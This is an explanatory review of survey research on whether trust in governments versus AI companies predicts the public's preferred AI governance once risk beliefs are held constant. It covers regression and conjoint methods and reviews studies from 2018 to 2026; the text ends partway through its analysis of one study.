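# Trust in Governments versus Corporations as a Predictor of Preferred AI Governance

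## The question and how surveys can answer it

Researchers who survey public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) often ask how far people trust governments, technology companies and other bodies with the technology. Some also ask who should govern it. Two people who both think advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe in their lifetimes can still disagree about who should govern it. One may want a national government to license the most powerful systems and shut down unsafe ones. The other may think officials understand the technology too poorly or might abuse the power, and so prefer to leave those decisions to the companies that build the systems. Since they agree about the risk, something else must explain their disagreement, and trust is an obvious candidate.

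The empirical question is whether trust predicts who people want to govern AI, among people with the same risk beliefs (how likely and how serious they think harm from AI is). This is hard to answer, mostly because few studies measure trust, risk beliefs and preferred governor in the same people and analyse them together.

### Who could govern advanced AI

Writers on AI strategy also pair the same danger with different governors. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) addresses misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its plans differ in how much political will they require. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses a head start of two to nine months.

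Under state-led governance, a national government sets and enforces the rules for advanced AI, or develops and runs the technology itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government will not let a start-up develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans).

Under company-led governance, AI developers set and police their own rules, which pollsters usually call industry self-regulation. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that corporations with shareholders around the world should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Companies would lead only in ownership and operation. The host government could still set safety standards and block dangerous products, so the proposal is far from self-regulation.

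Multilateral governance means that several states govern AI together, through a treaty, a shared agency or a joint research body. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Survey options do not always fit these categories. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, also offered respondents a public-private partnership, in which companies and public laboratories might jointly run powerful models under government licence. Respondents who choose this have not clearly sided with either the state or the companies.

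### Trust, demand for regulation and choice of governor

Institutional trust is a person's stated confidence that an institution will act competently and in the public interest. Researchers cannot observe it directly. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) use trust as their example of a construct, an abstract characteristic that researchers infer from answers to specific questions. For trust, these can cover another party's reliability, integrity or competence.

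Demand for regulation, the wish for binding rules on AI, differs from trust. It also differs from choice of governor, which concerns who should write and enforce those rules. Pollsters often blur the three, though people's answers on each can differ. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 49% of US respondents lacked confidence in their government to regulate AI in the public's best interests, and confidence in government was slightly lower than confidence in technology companies. Yet when pollsters asked US voters in July 2023 to choose between government regulation and self-regulation, 57% chose government, 18% chose self-regulation, and the rest were unsure. The samples differ, so the two polls cannot show how any individual combined these views, but they do make it unsafe to infer a preferred governor from a trust rating. The wording of the 2023 question may also have affected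 the result. It included an argument for each side, that industry "will move too quickly" and that industry "has more expertise", and Dreksler and colleagues warn elsewhere in the review that such arguments can shift answers.

The RAND survey separates demand for oversight from the choice of who should provide it, but mixes that choice with trust. In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered six or higher, and 48% gave the maximum. The next question was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" A respondent might trust a university consortium most but think an elected government should be in charge, and could not express both views in the answer. The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues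 interpret as a sign of no clear opinion, though people who distrusted every body on the list also had good reason to choose it.

Absolute trust is a person's confidence in one institution, while relative trust is how much more they trust one institution than another. Someone who rates their trust in government at three out of seven and in companies at one has low absolute trust in both, but positive relative trust in government. If people decide who should govern AI by comparing institutions, relative trust is the better predictor of their choice, and a survey needs questions about at least two institutions to measure it.

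### Predicting an answer independently of risk beliefs

The simplest measure of a link between two answers is the correlation, a number from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who score high on one question tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on the other, and zero when the answers have no straight-line relation. In the RAND survey, the importance people placed on US leadership in AI and their concern about Chinese leadership had a correlation of 0.56, so the two attitudes tended to go together, but many people held one without the other. Squaring the correlation gives 0.31, which means one answer accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other.

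If trust correlates with whom people want to govern AI, their beliefs about AI risk might explain the correlation. The table below gives invented answers from eight respondents, with trust and risk rated from 1 to 7 and support for state-led governance from 0 to 10.

| Invented respondent | Trust in government | Trust in companies | Relative trust in government | Belief in AI risk | Support for state-led governance |
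|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 3 | 1 | +2 | 6 | 8 |
| G | 6 | 4 | +2 | 6 | 8 |
| H | 4 | 2 | +2 | 6 | 8 |

The four people who trust companies more (A, B, C and E) give state-led governance an average of 4 points, and the four who trust government more (D, F, G and H) give it 7. Relative trust and support have a correlation of about 0.65, but this overstates the effect of trust because most of the people who trust government more also see a high risk. Among the low-risk respondents, D scores only one point above A, B and C. Among the high-risk respondents, F, G and H score one point above E. Risk beliefs therefore account for two points of the three-point gap between the groups.

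Regression with controls extends this like-with-like comparison to a whole sample. The researcher chooses an outcome and several possible predictors, then estimates how much the outcome changes with each predictor while the others, called controls, stay fixed. In the invented data, support is one point higher at +2 on relative trust than at −2 when risk is held fixed, and four points higher at 6 on risk than at 2 when trust is held fixed. Real answers scatter around such estimates, so researchers also report how uncertain the estimates are.

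Because surveys measure trust, risk and income on different scales, researchers often convert the results into standardised coefficients. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. A standardised coefficient is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one standard deviation change in the predictor. Here it is about 0.22 for relative trust and 0.87 for risk. Trust is the weaker predictor, but it still predicts support independently after the regression accounts for risk. If D had answered 3 and E had answered 8, the correlation between trust and support would still be 0.5, but the coefficient for trust would fall to zero.

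Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a regression of this kind on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to predict agreement that AI requires regulation. The predictors included perceived risk, trust in government, trust in technology firms, ideology, knowledge of AI and demographic characteristics, with a separate adjustment for each country. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms had a statistically significant link with support. Because the outcome was demand for regulation, the result leaves open whether trust affects which regulator people prefer.

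Even if trust strongly predicted the preference independently of other factors, that would not establish that trust causes it. People who already favour government regulation might come to think better of the government as a result. A third factor, such as party loyalty, could also raise both, and a regression adjusts only for factors that the researchers measured well. Controls can also remove part of the effect being studied. If distrust of companies makes AI seem more dangerous, and this shapes the preference, then controlling for beliefs about risk would hide some of trust's effect. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about trust after respondents had finished choosing between policies, so those choices may also have influenced the trust ratings.

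### What a conjoint experiment adds

Researchers also cannot tell from an ordinary poll question about who should regulate AI why respondents chose their answers. Someone who answers "the government" may care little about government itself and simply assume that public officials would put safety first. A conjoint experiment can separate these motives by asking respondents to judge alternatives whose features vary at random. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) showed how to estimate the causal effects of several features at once from such data. Earlier designs for survey experiments could not identify which part of a complex proposal had influenced people.

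Lundgren and Tallberg gave each respondent nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Every proposal had a purpose (protecting people from harm or promoting innovation), a body that would develop the regulation (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). For example, a respondent might compare safety rules that firms would develop nationally with innovation rules that governments would develop internationally. For each pair, respondents picked one proposal and then rated both from 1 to 7.

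One such choice provides little information, because the two proposals may differ in every feature. But across 256,302 proposals, those from governments and those from firms had the same mix of purposes and levels, so any difference in how often people chose them must come from the body named. Respondents picked the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, but this careless habit favoured no feature, because each appeared equally often in both positions.

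Lundgren and Tallberg report the results mainly as marginal means. A marginal mean is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, averaged over all the other features, and 50% indicates indifference. The average marginal component effect is the change in a proposal's chance of being chosen when one feature changes, averaged over the other features. Changing the purpose from innovation to safety raised that chance by about 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. The preference for government authorities over technology firms was about a quarter of that size, so the purpose of the rules affected people's choices far more than who made them.

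Because the researchers randomised only the features of the proposals, the experiment can establish the effects of those features but not of respondents' trust in government. When Lundgren and Tallberg divided the sample by trust in government, the higher-trust half leaned more strongly towards government authority. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, and it does not hold risk beliefs constant. Their survey contains all the measurements needed to test whether trust predicts the choice of governor after adjusting for risk beliefs, but the published analyses do not test this. They test whether trust predicts demand for regulation with that adjustment, and whether it is associated with the choice of governor without it.

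### Four rival accounts

Four explanations of the link between trust and preferred governance compete, and each forecasts a different pattern in survey data.

- If people prefer the governor they trust more, relative trust should predict their choice between government and companies even among respondents with identical risk beliefs.
- If distrust itself creates demand for regulation, people with little confidence in AI companies should want binding rules more than others do, including when they have little confidence in the government that would enforce them.
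- If beliefs about risk do most of the work, the coefficient for trust should shrink towards zero once a regression includes risk, while risk remains a strong predictor.
- If politics and nationality shape both answers, the link between trust and preference should weaken sharply among people who share a country and a party.

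## Whom the public and AI researchers trust to develop and manage AI

All four accounts begin with people's trust in institutions, and the most detailed early data on it come from the United States. In June 2018, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe published the answers to each question in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In their follow-up paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they also tested whether trust predicts support for AI. The survey measured trust and beliefs about risk but had no question on who should govern AI. It also predates ChatGPT by more than four years, so its figures serve as a historical baseline.

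### The 2018 baseline

To measure trust, Zhang and Dafoe asked people how much confidence they had in an institution to develop AI "in the best interests of the public". They asked separately how much confidence people had in it to "manage the development and use of AI" in those interests. Respondents could answer no confidence (scored 0), not too much (1), a fair amount (2), a great deal (3) or don't know.

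Each respondent was asked to rate only five institutions per question, chosen at random from a list of 15 for the first question and from a second list for the other. The paper reports that the second list also had 15 names, but the printed questionnaire has 13, which fits the number of ratings per name.

Asking each respondent about a random subset of institutions kept the survey short while covering about 20 institutions, each with roughly 600 to 830 ratings. But it made relative trust harder to measure, because that requires two ratings from the same person. The chance that a respondent rated both "U.S. federal government" and "Tech companies" as managers of AI was 5/13 × 4/12, or about 13%, which is about 256 of the 2,000 respondents. More of them rated some government body alongside some named company, but the survey is much better for comparing average ratings than for comparing one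 person's ratings.

For developing AI, 50% of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and 49% in the US military. Among the broad categories, tech companies came next at 44%, and the civilian government was far behind at 30%. For managing AI, 41% had that much confidence in tech companies and only 26% in the federal government, though the answer tables add up to closer to 42% and 27%. State governments and the United Nations scored about as low as the federal government. Respondents weren't asked about the military or university researchers managing AI, so the results don't show whether people would want either to regulate it.

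Tech companies' lead over the federal government depends partly on whether the survey names a specific company. Confidence in named companies to manage AI was 38% for Microsoft, 35% for Amazon, 33% each for Google and Apple, and 21% for Facebook, all lower than for "tech companies" in general. Google's lead over the government is less than half that of tech companies in general, and Facebook trails the government. The survey took place a few months after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. The scandal does not fully explain Facebook's low score, because in a pilot survey in July 2017, before the news broke, Zhang and Dafoe had already found much less confidence in Facebook than in other institutions.

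Most respondents (82%) agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, and 6% disagreed, but the statement did not specify who would manage them. Zhang and Dafoe also asked how important it was "for tech companies and governments" to carefully manage each of 13 problems, from biased hiring software to failures that kill a tenth of humanity. People rated all 13 as important, but because the question named companies and governments together, the ratings cannot show which of them people had in mind. Many may have had no view. Zhang and Dafoe cite another 2018 survey, by the Brookings Institution, in which half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed.

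### Did trust predict support for AI?

Earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology found that people who trust the institutions behind a technology tend to be more willing to accept it. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) looked for the same pattern with AI and reported no such pattern. People who doubt that trust matters can often use this conclusion to support their view, so the analysis behind it should be examined closely.

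The outcome was support for developing AI, scored from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Overall, 41% of the sample supported development and 22% opposed it. Each of the 2,000 respondents contributed five rows of data, one for each institution they had rated, with their single answer about support repeated in all five. The standard errors for the resulting 10,000 rows allowed for this repetition. Zhang and Dafoe sorted the institutions into four types (US government, international, corporate and other) and used "other", which included universities and non-profits, as the reference group.

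None of the coefficients differed detectably from zero. For confidence in institutions to develop AI, they were −0.02 for corporate actors, −0.01 for international ones and −0.01 for the US government, each with a standard error of 0.03. For confidence in institutions to manage AI, they were −0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, in the same order. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that trust in none of these types of institution predicted support for developing AI. They said they had not planned the analysis before seeing the data, so it is exploratory.

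There is a more serious problem, however. The published numbers suggest that the regression did not include people's trust ratings at all. A regression's model degrees of freedom count the terms it estimates, leaving out the intercept, and here Zhang and Dafoe report 79. The terms they describe can be counted:

- The demographic controls, such as age band, income band, party and religion, take up 19 terms.
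- Labels for three of the four types of institution take up 3.
- If the effect of each label can vary with each demographic characteristic, that adds 19 × 3 = 57.

These add up to exactly 79, which leaves no term for how much confidence a respondent expressed. Another regression in the same paper has this structure. It uses demographic characteristics, labels for the 13 problems, and every combination of the two to predict how important people thought each problem was. That makes 19 + 12 + 228 = 259 terms, which matches the number the paper reports. The structure makes sense there because the importance rating is the outcome. If Zhang and Dafoe reused it with support for AI as the outcome, they left out the trust ratings.

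A regression like this would return coefficients near zero whatever the real relationship was. A respondent who strongly supports AI has a 2 for support in all five of their rows, whether the institution in the row is Google, NATO or the FBI. Because the survey software picked those institutions at random, people who saw more companies should support AI about as much as people who saw more government agencies. The coefficients would therefore test whether the random selection worked.

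The count does not quite prove this, because three trust scores, one for each type, would use as many terms as three labels. But the paper describes a reference group, which labels need and scores do not, and this suggests the regression used labels. Only the analysis code could confirm it. Until someone checks the code or reruns the regression with the ratings clearly included, the result is poor evidence that trust has no link with support.

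A corrected analysis would still provide little evidence about governance preferences, because people who support AI development may differ on who should govern it. One enthusiast may want the companies left alone, while another wants a federal licensing agency so that development can continue safely. Trust in government could strongly predict which of these positions people take even if it had no relationship with enthusiasm for AI. The four accounts all concern who people think should govern AI or how much they want rules, but Zhang and Dafoe's regression used neither as its outcome.

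### What machine learning researchers answered

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) put a similar question about trust to researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were somewhat more likely than non-respondents to be academics.

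The researchers imagined each organisation "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and rated how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests, using the same 0-to-3 scale as the public. Zhang and colleagues compared the researchers' average ratings with those from 2018.

| Institution | US public, 2018 | Machine learning researchers, 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
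| Scientific associations | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Intergovernmental research bodies, such as CERN | 1.30 | 2.08 |
| United Nations | 1.06 | 1.74 |
| US government | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| US military | 1.56 | 0.73 (researchers in the US only) |
| Tech companies | 1.33 | 0.98 (average of ten named firms) |
| Microsoft | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| Google | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Facebook | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Researchers placed the most trust in scientific and international bodies. They gave intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, an average of 2.08, slightly above "a fair amount of trust". The European Union, which was not a separate item on the public's list, scored 1.98. The gaps between researchers and the public are large, and small differences in wording are unlikely to explain all of them. Familiarity may explain part of the gaps, since about a fifth of the public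 answered "don't know" about intergovernmental research organisations, while many researchers will have dealt with them directly.

The figures for tech companies, 0.98 for researchers and 1.33 for the public, are much less comparable. The public rated the phrase "tech companies", which drew more confidence than any individual company. Researchers weren't asked about that phrase, so their figure is the average of their ratings of ten firms, including three Chinese firms that each scored below 0.7. Both groups rated Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon by name, and the averages across those five are 1.06 for researchers and 1.13 for the public. Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from the difference in what each group was asked to rate. Researchers trusted Google and Microsoft more than the public did.

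The public's figures also need some caution. Zhang and colleagues describe the 1.30 and 1.33 as averages of the "develop" and "manage" answers, but their more detailed table gives 1.42 and 1.27 for intergovernmental research bodies, which average about 1.35, and 1.44 and 1.33 for tech companies, which average about 1.39. The discrepancy is too small to change the ranking of the two groups.

The public and AI researchers disagreed sharply about the military. Researchers working in the US gave the US military an average trust score of 0.73, below "not too much trust", while the public gave it 1.56, tying it with university researchers for the public's highest score. Only 56 US-based researchers answered this question, but the difference is about eight times the standard error of their average. Researchers in general also trusted the military of the country where they worked (0.83) less than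 its government (1.33). Their objections depended on how the military would use AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked about other researchers' work on particular applications, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on logistics.

There is little sign that working in industry made researchers trust companies more. Industry researchers rated Google 1.25 and OpenAI 1.21, while academics rated them 1.40 and 1.55. At most 37 industry researchers rated either company, so these differences are too uncertain to show that industry researchers trusted the companies less than academics did.

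The survey did not ask respondents to choose between state-led, company-led and multilateral governance. The closest question was whether research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should discuss the ethics of risky work before publishing it, which is a form of self-regulation. 59% agreed. Researchers who wanted AI safety to have higher priority, or who were more familiar with it, were more likely to agree. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether trust in any institution predicted the answer. The result therefore links a governance preference to something close to a risk belief, but does not test trust as a rival explanation.

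Researchers' views may well have changed since 2019. At the time, OpenAI had only just changed from a non-profit into a company that could pay investors limited profits, and few people outside the field had used a language model. Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and the public in 2024 and published the results in 2025, but it asked about confidence in government regulation and in companies' responsible use of AI, so its percentages are not comparable with these scores on a 0 to 3 scale.

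### Opinion changes and wording changes

More recent polls give very different levels of trust in AI companies. Dreksler and colleagues' 2025 review reports two US polls from 2023. In July, 82% of voters agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry, and 13% disagreed. In October, 48% of adults said they trusted tech companies to ensure that the AI they develop is safe, and 44% did not. Compared with the 41% of 2018, one could argue from the October poll that trust had risen slightly, or from the July poll that it had collapsed.

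Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. The July statement was hostile to executives, and some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them. It was also about self-regulation, and a person can believe that a company will make its own product safe, if only to protect its reputation, and still object to the company writing the rules for the whole industry. The July item is closer than the other to a preference about governance, so it measures trust poorly.

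British polls show a similar jump, but again the wording changed, and so did the polling organisation, so the rise is weak evidence that opinion changed. In May 2023, 18% of UK adults had any confidence that tech companies would develop AI responsibly. In October, 42% trusted the companies to ensure their AI was safe.

Comparisons within one poll are safer, because the same people answered similar questions at the same time. In the May poll, 66% of UK adults had little or no confidence in tech companies to develop AI responsibly, and 69% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. On those figures, the British public as a whole trusted the two about equally, though individuals may have strongly favored one over the other.

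The same review contains an international survey from October 2022 that helps explain why the military and universities rank so high. When asked about regulating and governing AI in the public's best interests, 47% of respondents had high or complete confidence in national universities, 47% in security and defence forces, 45% in international research organisations and 34% in technology companies. The ranking is broadly the same as the American one from 2018, although the question and countries were different. Unlike Zhang and Dafoe, the researchers asked about defence forces as regulators, and confidence was still high, so the military's high ranking is not limited to questions about developing AI.

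Many of these respondents accepted more than one kind of regulator. 67% accepted regulation by government and existing regulators, 67% by a dedicated independent regulator, and 64% by the industry that develops or uses AI. Polls that make people choose between government and self-regulation, such as the July 2023 US poll, therefore show which option people prefer, but not whether they reject the other.

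Many trust questions also cover only part of trust. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that their questions focused on whether institutions would act in the public interest, and suggest that later studies cover competence, transparency and honesty. People may doubt government's competence more than its intentions. Dreksler and colleagues cite the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual international survey, in which 63% of US adults and 66% of UK adults said regulators do not understand emerging technologies well enough to regulate them effectively. People who think officials mean well but lack expertise could give government a low rating on one survey and a fairly high one on another.

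By 2026 pollsters were increasingly asking about the individuals who run AI companies. In November, a YouGov daily question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), asked Americans to judge these leaders as a group. It didn't specify what the leaders were being trusted to do, so respondents might have been thinking about honesty in business, politics or personal conduct. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted each of nine prominent leaders. TechSpot, reporting on what appears to be the same poll of young Americans, gives 26% for Google's Sundar Pichai, 24% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 19% for Palantir's Alex Karp. These figures are low, but they can't be treated as a continuation of the 2018 series, because the sample was young and an executive's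 low score may partly mean that respondents had never heard of him.

People can also value AI companies' products without trusting the companies themselves. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), respondents judged positive statements about US AI companies, including that their products are useful and that their leaders are credible and trustworthy. The most positive associations were with access to information and scientific research. Averaging responses to such statements would combine satisfaction with a chatbot and confidence in the people who control it.

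CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The figure comes from the executive summary of a report by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI. The project consulted more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. It ranked trust in AI chatbots above trust in faith leaders, corporations and civil servants, but below trust in family doctors and public research institutions.

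According to the project's summary, people trust AI tools but distrust the companies behind them, so the 58% does not mean that they trust AI companies more than governments. Nor is it evidence of much support for government by AI. When asked directly, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, but CleanTechnica reports that only 3.7% would let it make the actual choice.

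The project calls its sample representative of the world, but about 60% of respondents chose to use AI in their personal lives every day. In the United States, YouGov (2026) found in February that 23% of adults used AI regularly. Differences between countries may explain some of that gap, and so may the AI-based interface the project used to collect answers, which probably appealed to people who already liked the technology. In the same YouGov poll, 58% of Americans said they trusted AI not much or not at all. That poll asked about trust in AI on its own, while the earlier 58% figure comes from comparing chatbots with politicians, whom many people rate very poorly, so the two results need not conflict.

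To show that opinion has changed, pollsters need to ask similar samples the same question over time. Dreksler and colleagues list the shortage of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in this field. The existing studies mostly track attitudes other than trust. Pew has found that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52%, as Euronews reports. A repeated survey in the review by Dreksler and colleagues found that the share of Americans who said AI needs regulation rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in 2022. These changes in concern and demand for regulation are probably real, but they don't show whether Americans trust companies or their government less with AI than they did in 2018.

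## The case that people prefer the governor they trust more

Few people can judge whether a new AI system is safe to release, but nearly everyone has an opinion of their government and of large companies. Supporters of the relative-trust account think people rely on those opinions instead, and want AI governed by whichever institution they expect to handle it more competently and honestly. A voter who expects Congress to be slow and AI companies to be reckless may still prefer Congress, because recklessness seems worse.

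The argument assumes that people who lack knowledge rely on trust, and that they compare institutions when they do. Most of the evidence for these assumptions comes from research on other technologies and on economic policy.

### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to judge the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, and to rate how much they knew about each one and how much they trusted the authorities that managed it. For hazards that people knew little about, those who trusted the authorities more tended strongly to see lower risks and greater benefits. For hazards they knew well, trust had no significant correlation with either judgement. If this pattern is general, trust should matter a great deal for advanced AI, which few people understand.

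A much larger replication found no such pattern. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 online workers in the United States and students in Germany and the Netherlands the same questions about 33 hazards. People who trusted the authorities more again perceived less risk, but the link was slightly stronger among those who felt well informed (a standardised coefficient of −0.18) than among those who felt ignorant (−0.15).

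In an exploratory analysis, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered more among people who felt they had little control over a hazard. Its coefficient was −0.13 for them and −0.10 for people who felt they had more control. An ordinary citizen has almost no control over how companies train AI models, so people might rely on trust however much they know. But the difference is small, and AI was not among the 33 hazards studied.

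Both studies asked how dangerous a hazard was, not who should manage it. Research on biotechnology provides better evidence that people compare institutions. *The “Trust Gap” Hypothesis* (Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen, 2003) used a 1999 survey of Europeans and a similar US survey from 2000. Trust in any single institution was only weakly related to how far people wanted to encourage biotechnology. But the difference between trust in one actor and trust in another, or "trust gap", predicted how much encouragement different countries gave to several applications.

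Priest and colleagues suggest that people were actively choosing between competing claims. But their result concerns national levels of support, and individuals within a country may not follow the same pattern. Like Zhang and Dafoe's regression, it concerns acceptance of a technology, not views on who should govern it.

### Relative trust and the role of the state

Pitlik and Kouba (2015), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, studied how large a role people want the state to play in the economy, which is much closer to a choice of governor. They were responding to Aghion and colleagues (2010), who argued that people who distrust others want more regulation even when they expect officials to be corrupt. Pitlik and Kouba pointed out that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust both officials and companies. More state control should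 appeal to them only if they distrust the state less than they distrust companies.

The published analysis covers about 130,000 people in 40 OECD or European Union countries. The estimates below come from a 2014 working paper with the same title, which covers 37 countries, with more than 100,000 people in each main regression. The data come from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two projects that repeat the same questions in many countries.

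Pitlik and Kouba measured support for intervention with three questions on which people placed themselves between opposing statements. The questions were whether private or government ownership of business should increase, whether individuals or the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, and whether competition is good or harmful. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, with higher scores for people who want a larger state role.

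Trust in the state was a person's average confidence in the civil service, the justice system, the government and parliament. Trust in companies was their confidence in "major companies". Both measures also run from 0 to 1, and each person's trust difference is their trust in the state minus their trust in companies. The regressions controlled for age, gender, income, education, health and employment. They also controlled for country and survey wave, so that differences between countries would not account for the result.

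People who trusted the state more than they trusted companies wanted the state to have a larger role. The coefficient for the trust difference was 0.070, so the regression predicts a gap of 0.14 on the index between someone with full confidence in the state and none in companies, and someone with the opposite views. The standardised coefficient was 0.09, which is a small effect, but the sample was large enough to estimate it precisely.

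Trust in strangers alone had almost no relationship with the index. But when Pitlik and Kouba allowed its effect to vary with the trust difference, the estimated effect was −0.004 + 0.052 × the trust difference. People who trusted strangers scored about 0.022 higher on support for intervention among those who rated the state half a scale above companies, and about 0.030 lower among those who rated companies half a scale above the state. These opposite effects had largely cancelled out in the average. In *Radical Distrust*, Pitlik and Rode (2019) later found, using data on up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies, that people who trust others hold more moderate views on intervention, which may also help explain the weak average.

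Political ideology does not explain the result. People who placed themselves further to the left wanted more intervention, but adding ideology to the regression only reduced the coefficient for the trust difference from 0.051 to 0.049.

However, trust in companies was a much stronger predictor than trust in the state. When Pitlik and Kouba entered the two separately, trust in companies had a coefficient of −0.093 (−0.12 standardised), while trust in the state had a coefficient of +0.022 (+0.02 standardised), which was not clearly different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of trust can therefore predict what people want even when nearly all of its predictive power comes from trust in companies.

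### What pure relative trust predicts

Pitlik and Kouba did not measure risk beliefs, and their survey had no questions about AI. To test the account for AI, a regression needs both kinds of trust as separate predictors, with risk beliefs held constant:

support = *a* + *b*₁ × government trust + *b*₂ × company trust + *b*₃ × risk

Here support means support for state-led governance, *a* is a constant, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the coefficients for government trust and company trust. If only relative trust matters, support depends on government trust minus company trust. Multiplying that difference by a coefficient *b* gives *b* × government trust − *b* × company trust, so *b*₁ should be positive and *b*₂ should be negative and equal in size.

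Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies*, derives the same prediction from what he calls the comparative institutions view, that people weigh the failures they expect from markets against those they expect from governments. If so, an equal rise in trust in both institutions should leave a person's preference unchanged.

Pitlik and Kouba's estimates have the predicted signs but are not equal in size, as the prediction also requires. Someone with full confidence in both the state and companies would score 0.071 lower on support for intervention than someone with no confidence in either, although neither person trusts one more than the other.

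### American views on slowing and banning AI

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, come closest to estimating this equation for AI. Their data come from a 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Between May and July, 1,099 US adults answered it, in a sample matched to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers built four predictors, each on a scale from 1 to 7:

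- **Trust in government** averages three answers: how far respondents trust governments as a part of AI systems, whether governments have the power to regulate AI development, and whether they have the power to enforce such rules effectively.
- **Trust in AI companies** averages how far respondents trust companies, whether they think the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they think an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions.
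- **Trust in AI technology** averages trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.
- **Perceived risk** averages agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations.

The first outcome, support for a slowdown, combined support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). The second, support for bans, averaged support for banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such systems, and the development of sentient AI. Most respondents backed these measures. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported regulation to slow AI and that support for the individual bans ranged from 63% to 70%.

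Bullock and colleagues estimated three models. Model 1 contained only demographic characteristics, political orientation and exposure to AI, and explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% in support for bans. Model 2 added the three kinds of trust, and Model 3 added perceived risk. The researchers estimated the equations for the two outcomes together because people who supported a slowdown more than the model predicted also tended to support bans more than it predicted. The table gives the standardised coefficients.

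| Predictor | Slowdown, Model 2 | Slowdown, Model 3 | Bans, Model 2 | Bans, Model 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 | not included | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

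Model 3's results for a slowdown match the prediction well. The coefficients for government and company trust have opposite signs, and their sizes differ by only 0.02, less than the standard error of either. The match also holds without standardising the answers. On the original seven-point scales, one more point of government trust goes with about 0.16 points more support, and one more point of company trust goes with about 0.12 points less.

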